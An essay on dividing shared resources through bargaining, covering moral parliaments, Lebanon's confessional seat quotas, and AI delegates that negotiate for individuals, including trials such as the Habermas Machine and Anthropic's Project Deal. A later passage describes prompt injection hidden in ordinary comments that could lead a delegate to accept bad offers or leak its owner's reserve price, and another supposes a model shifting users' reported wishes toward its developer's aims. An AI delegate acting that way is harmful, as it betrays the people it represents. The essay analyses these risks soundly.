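Philosophers have worked out rules for bargaining between values in a simpler setting, where one uncertain person holds all the values. Bostrom (2009) suggested, as a rough metaphor, that someone unsure which moral theory is true could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates. Newberry and Ord (2021) made this more precise in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate, trade votes, propose compromises and then vote.

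In one example of a moral parliament, Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to a view on which only human welfare counts, 30% to one that also counts vertebrates such as pigs, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a rule against ever eating pork. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. If she followed the theory she finds most likely, she would eat the pie, although she thinks there is a 60% chance that this is wrong. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would eat the clams, which have a 50% chance of being permissible. In the parliament, 60 of the 100 delegates strongly oppose the pie and 10 strongly oppose the clams, but nobody minds the curry much, so the delegates probably settle on curry.

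The delegates have a reason to settle because of the voting rule, which Newberry and Ord call proportional chances voting. An option that gets 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning. Under majority rule, a theory with 51 of 100 delegates could ignore the other 49, but here it gains by offering them something they can accept. If the Gardeners and the Settlers each had half the seats, and the Gardeners' option kept the Settlers out of space altogether, each side would face an even chance of getting nothing it wanted. Both would prefer the division that gives them 1.0 and 0.99.

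The parliament also removes one way a theory can gain when its rival is split into versions. Suppose someone gives 10% credence to egoism and 90% to utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions. A rule that follows the single most likely theory would choose egoism, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9%. In a parliament of 100 delegates, utilitarianism would have 90, whether they sit as one party or ten.

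### When the seats stand for people

Several parts of this design stop working when the delegates represent groups of people. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* distinguishes a person's own moral uncertainty from moral disagreement between people, and notes that philosophers have studied the two in separate traditions. Kira can allocate seats according to her own confidence in each moral theory. Nobody has the authority to do that for a world of Catholics, Hindus and utilitarians, so the parties have to negotiate the seats before anything else.

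The lottery is also harder to accept. It would be strange for Kira to act on a view she thinks is 1% likely to be true because a lottery picked it. Newberry and Ord therefore let the delegates believe that chance will decide, but then choose the option with the most votes. They point out that delegates in a real parliament would realise this. Real communities would have to either hold the lottery, and accept a 1% chance that a group with 1% of the seats decides what happens to the galaxies, or use majority rule and lose much of the incentive to compromise.

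The outcome of majority voting can also depend on the order of votes, which Newberry and Ord treat as a serious theoretical defect. Suppose three communities, each with a third of the seats, have to choose among three plans for a region. Two thirds may prefer plan A to plan B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. If the parliament compares two plans and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the plan that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of votes decides the outcome.

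Unlike the theories in Kira's head, communities can also walk out or raise an army, so a community's number of seats may not reflect its disagreement point, which is what it would get if bargaining failed. Its representatives have careers and rivals, whereas an imaginary delegate wants only what the theory recommends.

### Lebanon's seats

Lebanon has divided its parliament among religious communities for most of the past century. France created the country in its present borders in 1920, and the 1926 constitution provided for deputies elected along sectarian lines, according to Country Studies, a US government series. A 1932 census by the French authorities counted 861,399 Lebanese, including emigrants, and identified most of them as Christians. According to Country Studies, the allocation of seats was based on that census.

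When Lebanon became independent in 1943, its leaders made an unwritten agreement, the National Pact. Christian leaders gave up French protection and Muslim leaders gave up the hope of joining a larger Arab state. The president would be a Maronite, a member of the country's largest Christian church. The prime minister would be a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. There would be six Christian deputies for every five Muslims, so every parliament until the civil war had a number of seats divisible by eleven.

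Each electoral district had several seats, and the law assigned each seat to a sect. The American think tank FPRI (2016) gives the example of a district with two Maronite seats, two Sunni seats and one seat for the Druze, a small faith with roots in Islam. Candidates could run only for their own sect's seats, but every voter in the district could vote for every seat. A Maronite candidate therefore often needed Sunni votes. According to MERIP's *Skirting Democracy* (1997), this encouraged candidates of different sects to form joint lists.

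Muslims became the majority, but the ratio of seats stayed the same, and Carnegie Endowment (2010) lists their dissatisfaction with it among the issues behind the civil war that began in 1975. The ratio changed only after 15 years of fighting and well over 100,000 deaths. The Taif agreement of 1989 gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats and moved some of the president's powers to the cabinet. It raised the total from 99 seats, 54 of them Christian, to 108, so Muslims could gain nine seats without Christians losing any. A 1992 law raised the total to 128, despite strong Christian opposition to that year's election.

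| Community | Seats before the war | Seats since 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Maronite | 30 | 34 |
| Greek Orthodox | 11 | 14 |
| Greek Catholic | 6 | 8 |
| Armenian Orthodox | 4 | 5 |
| Other Christians | 3 | 3 |
| **All Christians** | **54** | **64** |
| Sunni | 20 | 27 |
| Shia | 19 | 27 |
| Druze | 6 | 8 |
| Alawite | 0 | 2 |
| **All Muslims, including Druze and Alawites** | **45** | **64** |

The prewar figures come from the Peace Accords Matrix, a University of Notre Dame database, and the current ones from FPRI.

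The new division has been as rigid as the old one. Lebanon has not held a census since 1932, and The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement* explains that reliable numbers could upset the whole system, which covers cabinet posts and public jobs as well as seats. Unofficial estimates put Christians at about a third of the population. If that is right, each Christian has twice the weight of each Muslim, because Christians hold half the seats. The Shia are perhaps 30% of the population and have 21% of the seats.

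Tomasik says he would not accept a poor bargain now for a movement he expects to grow. In 1943, a growing community in Lebanon had the same reason to hold out, while a shrinking one had good reason to settle. The Shia have since gained power through Hezbollah, a party that built an army that was for years stronger than the state's. Its influence came from what it could do if talks failed rather than from its deputies.

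### What the list does to the people on it

Lebanon recognises 18 religious communities, and religious courts decide marriage and divorce cases. The state offers no civil marriage, so couples of different faiths often marry in Cyprus. A child normally takes the father's sect. Someone who belongs to no sect has no seat to run for, however many voters agree with them.

The rules strengthen sect leaders because they compete only with members of their own community for a seat, a ministry or the speaker's chair. Leaders can also give supporters the public jobs reserved for their sect, so voters who need work have a practical reason to stay loyal. Several militia commanders joined the government after the civil war. One of them, Nabih Berri, became speaker in 1992 and still held the office more than thirty years later. In 2019 huge crowds demanded that the leaders of every sect resign. About a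 dozen newcomers associated with the protests won seats in 2022, but each had to stand as a member of a sect.

The system's defenders have a reasonable case. Farid el Khazen's *Lebanon's First Postwar Parliamentary Election, 1992* notes that Lebanon elected nine parliaments and five presidents between 1943 and 1975 in increasingly competitive elections, which was unusual for a developing country. None of the large communities could govern alone, so none had to fear that losing an election would mean losing everything. After a war in which militias had divided the country among themselves, Lebanon remained one state. According to PSA Parliaments (2024), a group of political scientists, the Taif agreement made "common coexistence" the foundation of peace. An equal split also gives nobody a reason to argue about which side has more people, and Rafic Hariri, the prime minister who led much of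 the reconstruction, is often credited with saying that the Lebanese had stopped counting.

It is hard to tell how much of this the seats explain. The war had other causes, including Palestinian fighters based in Lebanon and the rivalry between Syria and Israel, and Syria's army then occupied much of the country until 2005, so the war and the peace after it don't prove whether either division of seats worked. The delay in changing the ratio is better evidence against fixed shares. The ratio of six to five lasted 46 years, with no procedure for revising it, and the communities it favoured could always refuse a change.

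Under the Taif agreement, parliament was supposed to plan the abolition of sectarian politics. Once the Lebanese had elected a parliament without sectarian quotas, a new Senate would represent the religious communities and deal only with major national questions. More than three decades later, Lebanon has neither the Senate nor a parliament without quotas. A division of space could copy the Taif plan by giving the shares to individuals and giving communities a say only over matters such as holy places.

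On 5 October 2026 a parliamentary subcommittee met to discuss draft electoral laws. Critics accused its chairman, Elias Bou Saab, of diverting attention from Hezbollah's weapons, according to Naharnet's *Bou Saab after electoral law session* (2026). The subcommittee is considering ten proposals on subjects including the Senate, the representation of sects, electoral districts and the votes of Lebanese abroad (Libnanews' *Legislation*). Emigrants could vote in their home districts, where they might change the result, or elect deputies of their own. The 1932 census had shown how much depends on whether emigrants are counted. Two days after the meeting, Libnanews' *Prolonger le Parlement jusqu'en 2030* (2026) reported talk of extending the present parliament's term to 2030, but no decision or agreement.

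### Where one community ends

Lebanon could start from churches and mosques that already kept lists of members, but moral views have no such lists, and people who share a label may want very different futures. Two classical utilitarians, who both want to maximise happiness, could still disagree about which minds and experiences produce the most of it. *Convergence and Compromise* predicts that differences like these will grow as technology lets people pursue their exact ideals. Tomasik treats each egoist as a separate party, since each wants copies of a different person. If every party had equal weight, a thousand egoists would count for a thousand times as much as all the utilitarians who agreed with one another.

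Even a community with clear boundaries needs someone to speak for it. Teresa's bishops could speak for Catholics, but they forbid contraception, which many Catholics use. Delegates elected by Catholics might be closer to what Catholics think, though someone would still have to decide whether people who never go to Mass could vote.

Most people also hold several values. *Stratified Utopia* starts from this fact, since its author wants both weekend parties and the greatest possible good. Lebanon assigns each citizen to one sect, which hides such mixtures. A better rule would give each person one vote to divide among communities. Teresa might give half of hers to the Catholics, 30% to those who want wild galaxies and 20% to those who want a comfortable life near Earth, while her neighbour gave all of his to comfort. An AI delegate could keep track of Teresa's split and adjust it as she changed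 her mind.

How much each community should count is a separate choice. It hardly matters for the Gardeners and the Settlers, because trade gives each nearly everything at almost any weights, but it determines how much Annie's and Bob's religions each get. If one has two billion followers and the other one billion, weighting by followers gives them two thirds and one third, while equal weights give them half each. But weighting by followers rewards growth in numbers, just as equal shares per person do. Weighting by wealth would make an American Catholic count for more than 80 times as much as a Nigerian one, based on the national averages given earlier.

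Dividing by strength of conviction seems fairer to small groups that care intensely, but any group can claim to care intensely. Newberry and Ord's parliament avoids this by giving each theory a fixed number of delegates, who can concede on minor questions to win on important ones. A fixed allotment of votes could also work for people. Suppose each person has 100 points to spread over ten regions of space. The Gardeners put all of theirs on the nearest region and the Settlers put 10 on each. If the communities are the same size, the Gardeners win the nearest region by 100 to 10 and the Settlers win the other nine unopposed. Exaggerating doesn't help, because points put on one region can't be used on another. Voters could still gain by guessing what others will do and moving points away from regions they are sure to win.

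Communities can also gain by splitting if each has the same weight. Suppose the parties are Christians, Muslims, Hindus, Buddhists and people of no religion, with a fifth each. If the Christians split into Catholics, Orthodox and Protestants, there are seven parties and the Christians hold three sevenths, or 43%. Lebanon prevents this by fixing the Christian and Muslim halves before it divides them among sects. When the Alawites gained two seats, these came out of the Muslim half, so the Christians lost none. The drawback is that nobody outside the two halves has a seat. A worldwide version would first need agreement on the main groups, including whether people of no religion form one community or several.

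## AI delegates that represent people one by one

If every person on Earth could negotiate separately, nobody would have to decide whether, for example, Catholics and Protestants are one party or two. So far there have been too many people to do this. The 8.2 billion people alive today form about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and someone who spent one minute with each of the others would need about 15,600 years. The 193 members of the United Nations form only 18,528 pairs, and their ambassadors can meet in one hall.

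Besides talking, people have to find others to trade with, decide what they would accept, write an agreement and make sure that everyone keeps it. Economists call these transaction costs. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if these costs were low enough, a factory and its neighbours could settle a dispute over smoke without regulation. They rarely are, so governments make one rule for everybody, and political parties and churches combine millions of people's wishes into a few positions that a few leaders can bargain over.

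Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), argues that AI could remove most of these costs. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone has an AI delegate that knows their wishes in detail and can deal with millions of other delegates at once. Residents of a street where a child has asthma might charge diesel trucks more to drive through, and a truck's delegate would then either pay them or choose another route. If a factory wanted to raise its emissions, the delegates of 10,000 residents could instantly form a bloc and ask for a single price.

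Tyler John, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as tylermjohn, has called for a "bargain solver", which would work out how to give the members of a group as much as possible of what they want, weighted by how much each thing matters to them. Such a tool could also divide the long-term future. He complains that existing attempts at democratic AI make a model follow the written conclusions of a citizens' assembly, without using AI to reach better conclusions. Krier's delegates would negotiate with one another, but a solver could compute the result from one report per person, which would take 8.2 billion reports instead of 3.4 × 10¹⁹ conversations. John does not expect to do very well from trade himself, because he mostly wants stars and thinks other people will too.

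### From a person's wishes to a binding deal

Any such system has to learn what people want. Krier expects delegates to learn this from many conversations and from settings that people adjust. He cites research suggesting that principles drawn from a few of a person's stated preferences can predict their other judgments. Such predictions probably work best where people have made similar choices before. Teresa has chosen between flats and between jobs, but never between one nearby galaxy and ten distant ones.

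An AI delegate has to check its account of a person's wishes with her. It could show her a summary and some sample trades, and revise the summary when she objects. She might have the patience for thirty such questions, and the delegate would have to guess her answers to millions of others.

A system of AI delegates would also have to propose packages that nobody had thought of. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Brexit referendum, in which British voters could choose only to stay in the European Union or leave it, even if more of them would have supported something in between. A language model can write new options and estimate who would like them.

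Choosing one package requires a rule, and Nash's formula would work with individuals as the parties. A solver that applied it with each Gardener and Settler as a separate party would reach the same division that the two communities would negotiate, without anyone having to found or lead a Gardeners' party.

Enforcement is the last step. For small deals, Krier suggests reputation scores and automatic escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until both sides have done their part. He thinks courts and a state still have to back the contracts. In a distant galaxy, the AI guards on the probes would have to do the courts' job.

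Someone also has to prevent any one person from sending many delegates. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes two approaches. A platform can require users to log in, but one user could still run many agents. Proof of personhood, which uses biometrics or other methods to identify each person once, would be more reliable, but only if nearly everyone adopted it. Until then, anyone without such an identity would have no delegate.

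### What the trials have found

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained a model to mediate between people who disagree about politics. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes an opinion, and the model drafts statements that the group might endorse. It predicts how each member would rank the drafts, then uses a voting rule to combine these rankings and choose a draft. The members criticise the chosen draft, and the model revises it.

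The experiments had 5,734 participants, who preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Participants found the model's statements clearer, but the statements were no better at including the minority's position. Disagreement fell in groups that used the model but not in groups without a mediator. The results were similar in a citizens' assembly whose members matched the country's demographics.

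According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg replied that participants may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood its designers' choices, such as how to rank the drafts. A simpler problem for dividing resources is that people can endorse a statement without giving anything up. A group could unanimously agree that everyone should get a fair share of the galaxies and be no closer to dividing them.

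Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents for their views on abortion policy and set out to represent them with five statements, each standing for 20 people, rather than one statement that everybody could accept. A language model wrote possible statements and predicted how well each would capture each person's view. The procedure looks for the statement and group of 20 people for which the lowest predicted rating in the group is as high as possible. It assigns the statement to that group, sets those people aside, and repeats the search among the rest.

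This procedure guarantees that if any 20 people would all give some statement at least a certain score, at least one of them is assigned a statement they would score at least that high. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, but it assumes that the model answers perfectly. Fish and colleagues tested the result by asking a new sample of 100 people how well their assigned statement captured their view. Of these, 84 answered "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose an answer below "well". The 20 people who shared a statement did not have to know one another or choose a leader, so a procedure like this might represent value communities without anyone having to list them.

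Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words. If nine people in ten hold one opinion, that opinion gets nine tenths of the words. They proved that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. They tested this version on online drug reviews and on suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, in groups of 41 to 80 people. It typically beat simpler methods by 10% to 40% on average, and by about 40% for the person a quarter of the way up from the worst represented.

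However, these scores are GPT-4o's estimates of how satisfied each person would be, on a scale from 1 to 6, not people's own ratings. When Boehmer and colleagues used two methods to make the same model predict the same people's views, the answers agreed only weakly. Two delegates given exactly the same information by Teresa might therefore vote quite differently if they relied on different methods. Boehmer and colleagues advise using their system to inform political decisions, not to automate them.

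Each of their runs used at least 9.6 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or at least 120,000 per person. Covering all of humanity at that rate would take about 10¹⁵ tokens, and more if the number per person rose with the size of the group.

Unlike these trials, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved bargaining, and over real goods. In December 2025 the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each had $100 to spend. Claude agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting the people they represented. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. On average, participants rated the deals as fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already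 owned, which checking with him might have prevented.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals did not count. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, or Claude Opus 4.5, then its best. On average, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more for the same item, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker model cost buyers and sellers roughly an eighth of the price.

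The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on a seven-point scale, and the people with the stronger model rated theirs 4.05. Twenty-eight people had the stronger model in one of the two mixed markets and the weaker model in the other. Of these, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's, a difference that chance could easily produce. Instructing an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference, although Anthropic notes that other researchers have found that instructions matter.

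The evidence for the price gap is fairly convincing in this market because Anthropic compared sales of the same items. But the participants were volunteers from one company, trading with colleagues for small sums, and nobody was trying to cheat them. The gap could be larger or smaller between strangers with a lot at stake. If the gap were the same size, someone who traded their whole share of the future ten times and lost an eighth each time would keep about a quarter of it.

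### What people gain from a seat of their own

The strongest argument for individual delegates is that they would represent minorities who are outvoted in every country. Suppose ten countries have 100 million people each, and in each country 10 million want to keep some galaxies wild. If each government negotiates for its majority, nobody at the talks asks for wild galaxies. If people negotiate individually, the 100 million who want wild galaxies are a tenth of all the parties. Under a rule like that of Fish and colleagues, they could claim about a tenth of the result, even if they had never met. The people of Taiwan, who are shut out of the seabed and orbit talks, would also have delegates.

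Individual delegates can also handle mixed values like Teresa's. A minister or bishop who negotiated for her would have to take a position that suited millions of other people. Her own delegate could accept less comfort near Earth in exchange for more wild galaxies.

Leaders would find it harder to capture the proceeds if each person's share went directly to that person. There would be no common treasury to divert, as there was in Tonga, and no reserved jobs to hand out, as there are in Lebanon. But people would then have more reason to seek control of whoever supplied the delegates.

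### Who else has a hand in the delegate

Krier expects differences between delegates to matter little in the long run. Bargaining that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies, and he points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. In the meantime, governments could give people vouchers to pay for a basic delegate. *Project Deal* is evidence against relying on vouchers, since its stronger and weaker models came from the same company and were on sale at the same time. A voucher for the weaker one would have let people bargain, but at a steady loss. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Coasean Singularity* that cheap agents can also clog a market or make its prices harder to understand. A rich person's agents might, for example, flood other people's agents with offers.

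Giving everybody the same model is the obvious remedy, but it would also give the model's developer a lot of influence. Suppose one company's model represented two billion people and moved each person's reported wishes 1% towards what the company wanted. The company would gain about as much influence as if it had 20 million delegates of its own. This might happen unintentionally if the model had picked up a preference in training.

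In Krier's scheme, the law limits what any delegate may do, its provider sets further terms, and within those limits the delegate serves its user. A provider could, for example, bar its delegates from discussing certain subjects. Krier relies on competition to keep providers loyal, expecting customers to leave a bad delegate for a better one. But the people who got worse prices from Haiku didn't know they should leave, and someone who gets a poor share of the galaxies can't fix it by switching delegates afterward. It would help to assign people at random to models from several developers, since no developer would then control the outcome and no group could buy the best model, though some people would still be unlucky in the model they got.

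A delegate that reads messages from strangers can also be attacked. Boehmer and colleagues warn that a participant could hide instructions to the model in an ordinary comment. In a negotiation, such instructions might tell a delegate to accept a bad offer or reveal the lowest offer its owner would take. A buyer who learned that Teresa would sell a galaxy for $250 would have no reason to offer her $25,000. Krier thinks cryptography can help, for instance through zero-knowledge proofs, which let one side verify a claim without seeing the data behind it. These techniques protect data in dealings between delegates, but the company that runs Teresa's delegate may still hold a detailed record of what she wants.

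People can mislead their own delegates, too. Under Nash's formula, someone whose satisfaction grows only with the square root of their share gets a third when bargaining with someone who values every galaxy equally. They would get half if they convinced the system that they also valued every galaxy equally. An interviewer who knew a person's history might catch a lie about flats or jobs, but hardly anything in that history reveals how much the person would want a thousandth galaxy.

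Krier proposes rules that reward honesty. In his example, homeowners privately enter the lowest price they would accept from a developer, and software combines these into one offer that pays everyone the same. Anyone who exaggerates risks killing the deal. That is mostly right, but the owner whose price sets the offer can sometimes gain by exaggerating. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30. The common price has to be at least 30, or the third won't sell. If the third asks for 40 and the developer is willing to pay 120 in total, all three get 40. Krier would also tax people regularly on the price they claim, which makes exaggeration expensive. But the tax also makes honesty expensive for people like the Gardeners, who value their holy places at more than any buyer could pay.

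### A seat without the power to refuse

A delegate can argue for Teresa, but it can't give her anything to fall back on if the talks fail. Krier's homeowners can refuse an offer because they own their houses and a court would stop the developer from building anyway. He accepts that bargaining can't settle who starts with which rights, which is a collective choice, and that nobody can enforce a contract against a ruler who controls the enforcement. He hopes that public records of every deal, along with automated audits, would make it politically damaging for a government to take what belongs to its citizens. That seems plausible where people can vote a government out, but much less so where a government has replaced its soldiers and police with machines.

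Delegates might give people some power to refuse by making it easier for them to act together. A strike often fails because each worker doubts that the others will join. If delegates could make and verify millions of conditional promises in an hour, they could organise a general strike that no union could manage today. The threat of a strike would be strongest while the economy still needed people's work, so people who rely on that threat have good reason to want an agreement before AI can replace them.

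Giving every person a veto would make agreement almost impossible. Even if each of the 8.2 billion had only one chance in a billion of refusing, the chance that everyone would sign is about 0.03%. Some number of people must therefore be able to bind the rest, so each person's protection depends on limits to what the others may decide for them.

### What everyone wants and nobody will pay for

Perfect delegates could still leave everyone worse off, for a reason given in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). Many people care about ending distant poverty, or would like the universe to contain more happy lives, whoever pays for it. Forethought calls these moral public goods. No one values them enough to fund them alone, but everybody might prefer a world in which all contributed.

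In Forethought's example, a million people own a galaxy each. They can fill it with simulations of themselves or with flourishing strangers. Everybody values the strangers, wherever they live, but values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much for the same resources. Nobody cares about other people's simulations. If a galaxy full of one's own simulations is worth 1, the possible results for one person are these:

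| One person's choice | If nobody else pays for strangers | If everybody else does |
|---|---|---|
| Fills their galaxy with simulations of themselves | 1 | about 1,001 |
| Fills their galaxy with strangers | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Each person gains about 1 by choosing the simulations, whatever the others do. So everyone chooses them and gets 1, even though they could all have had 1,000.

The outcome now depends heavily on the size of the parties. Suppose the million people belong to countries of 10,000, and each country can tax its members. A country that filled all its galaxies with strangers would give each of its citizens 10 instead of 1, so it would gain even if no other country followed. A country of 500 would give its citizens only 0.5, so it would choose simulations. In this example, any group that can tax more than 1,000 members will choose the common good, and smaller groups won't. If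 each person is a separate party with full control of their share, everyone falls below that threshold.

The threshold may be far higher than 1,000. Forethought's other example has 10 billion people who share $100 trillion equally, need some ordinary comforts, and value simulations of themselves five billion times as much as strangers. Acting separately, they spend $4 trillion on comforts, $96 trillion on simulations and nothing on strangers. If they all agree to give together, each dollar one person gives brings in $10 billion, which makes strangers twice as good a purchase as simulations. They then spend $1 trillion on comforts and $99 trillion on strangers. China and India together have fewer than three billion people, too few for even a joint government to pay for strangers on its own account.

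Bigger units don't help if one person controls them. A dictator who owned the $100 trillion would spend $400 on comforts and the rest on simulations, because nobody else would share the cost of helping strangers. Forethought concludes that power should be spread widely, but that people also need a way to make everyone contribute.

These results depend on what people want. Forethought mentions that many people today seem to give away a fixed share of their income, regardless of how much good it does. Coordination would not change how much such people gave. If people's desire for private goods levels off as they get richer, many owners who can't coordinate can spend less in total on common goods than a single owner of the same resources would.

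### Rules for paying together

Delegates could offer people an assurance contract, under which signers contribute only if enough others sign. If everyone has to sign, a single refusal cancels the deal, but if 90% is enough, each person will hope to be among the 10% who get the benefit without contributing.

Forethought modelled a contract among 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on a common good at 1% of a dollar spent on their private good. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1 and everybody gets a benefit worth $9. When nobody knows what the others will do, the model's best outcome is that each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the common good at 0.001% of their private one, it almost never succeeds, although each signer would get $900 of benefit for $1. The model covers a single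 round with no communication, so delegates that could talk and watch one another might do better. Forethought has looked less closely at contracts with several rounds.

A dominant assurance contract also pays the signers a little if the deal fails. This makes signing more attractive, but does nothing about people who expect the deal to succeed without them. Quadratic funding rewards broad support, so if 100 people each give $1 to a project, it receives $10,000, which is $9,900 more than they gave. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* recommends quadratic funding for discovering what people want, but notes that it needs outside money.

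Individual delegates may even make free-riding easier. Forethought worries that people with advanced technology will alter their own minds to stop caring about a common good and so avoid being asked to pay for it. Teresa's delegate could get the same result by falsely reporting that she doesn't care.

A tax avoids the problem because a vote for it binds everyone. The million owners would all vote to fill their galaxies with strangers, since they can choose only between 1,000 and 1, not 1,001. Forethought currently considers government taxation the best approach, though it admits that a majority may ignore a minority's causes and make the minority pay for the majority's.

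A treaty could build this in by reserving part of the resources before handing out shares. If it reserved half of each galaxy for strangers, each of the million people would get 500.5. Delegates could then vote on how to spend the reserve, under a rule that gave a tenth of the people control of about a tenth of it, so that minorities could fund their own causes. Splitting the reserve has a drawback, however, because a cause that few people share benefits few people. Someone would also have to collect the reserve. The AI guards on the probes could do so if the treaty allowed it, but they would then need more power than they would need to enforce only the narrow code Forethought wants.

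People will also disagree about whether to pool money nationally or worldwide. Forethought imagines a world of 10 billion in which a billion nationalists value their nation's flourishing at a hundredth of their private goods, and everyone's flourishing at a ten-thousandth. If all the nationalists pay into a national fund, each dollar a nationalist gives is worth 10 million times as much to them as a dollar spent privately. If the whole world pays into a common fund, each dollar is worth only a million times as much to them as a dollar spent privately. The nationalists would therefore prefer their own state to collect the money, and a worldwide reserve would be much easier to create before states received their shares than afterwards.
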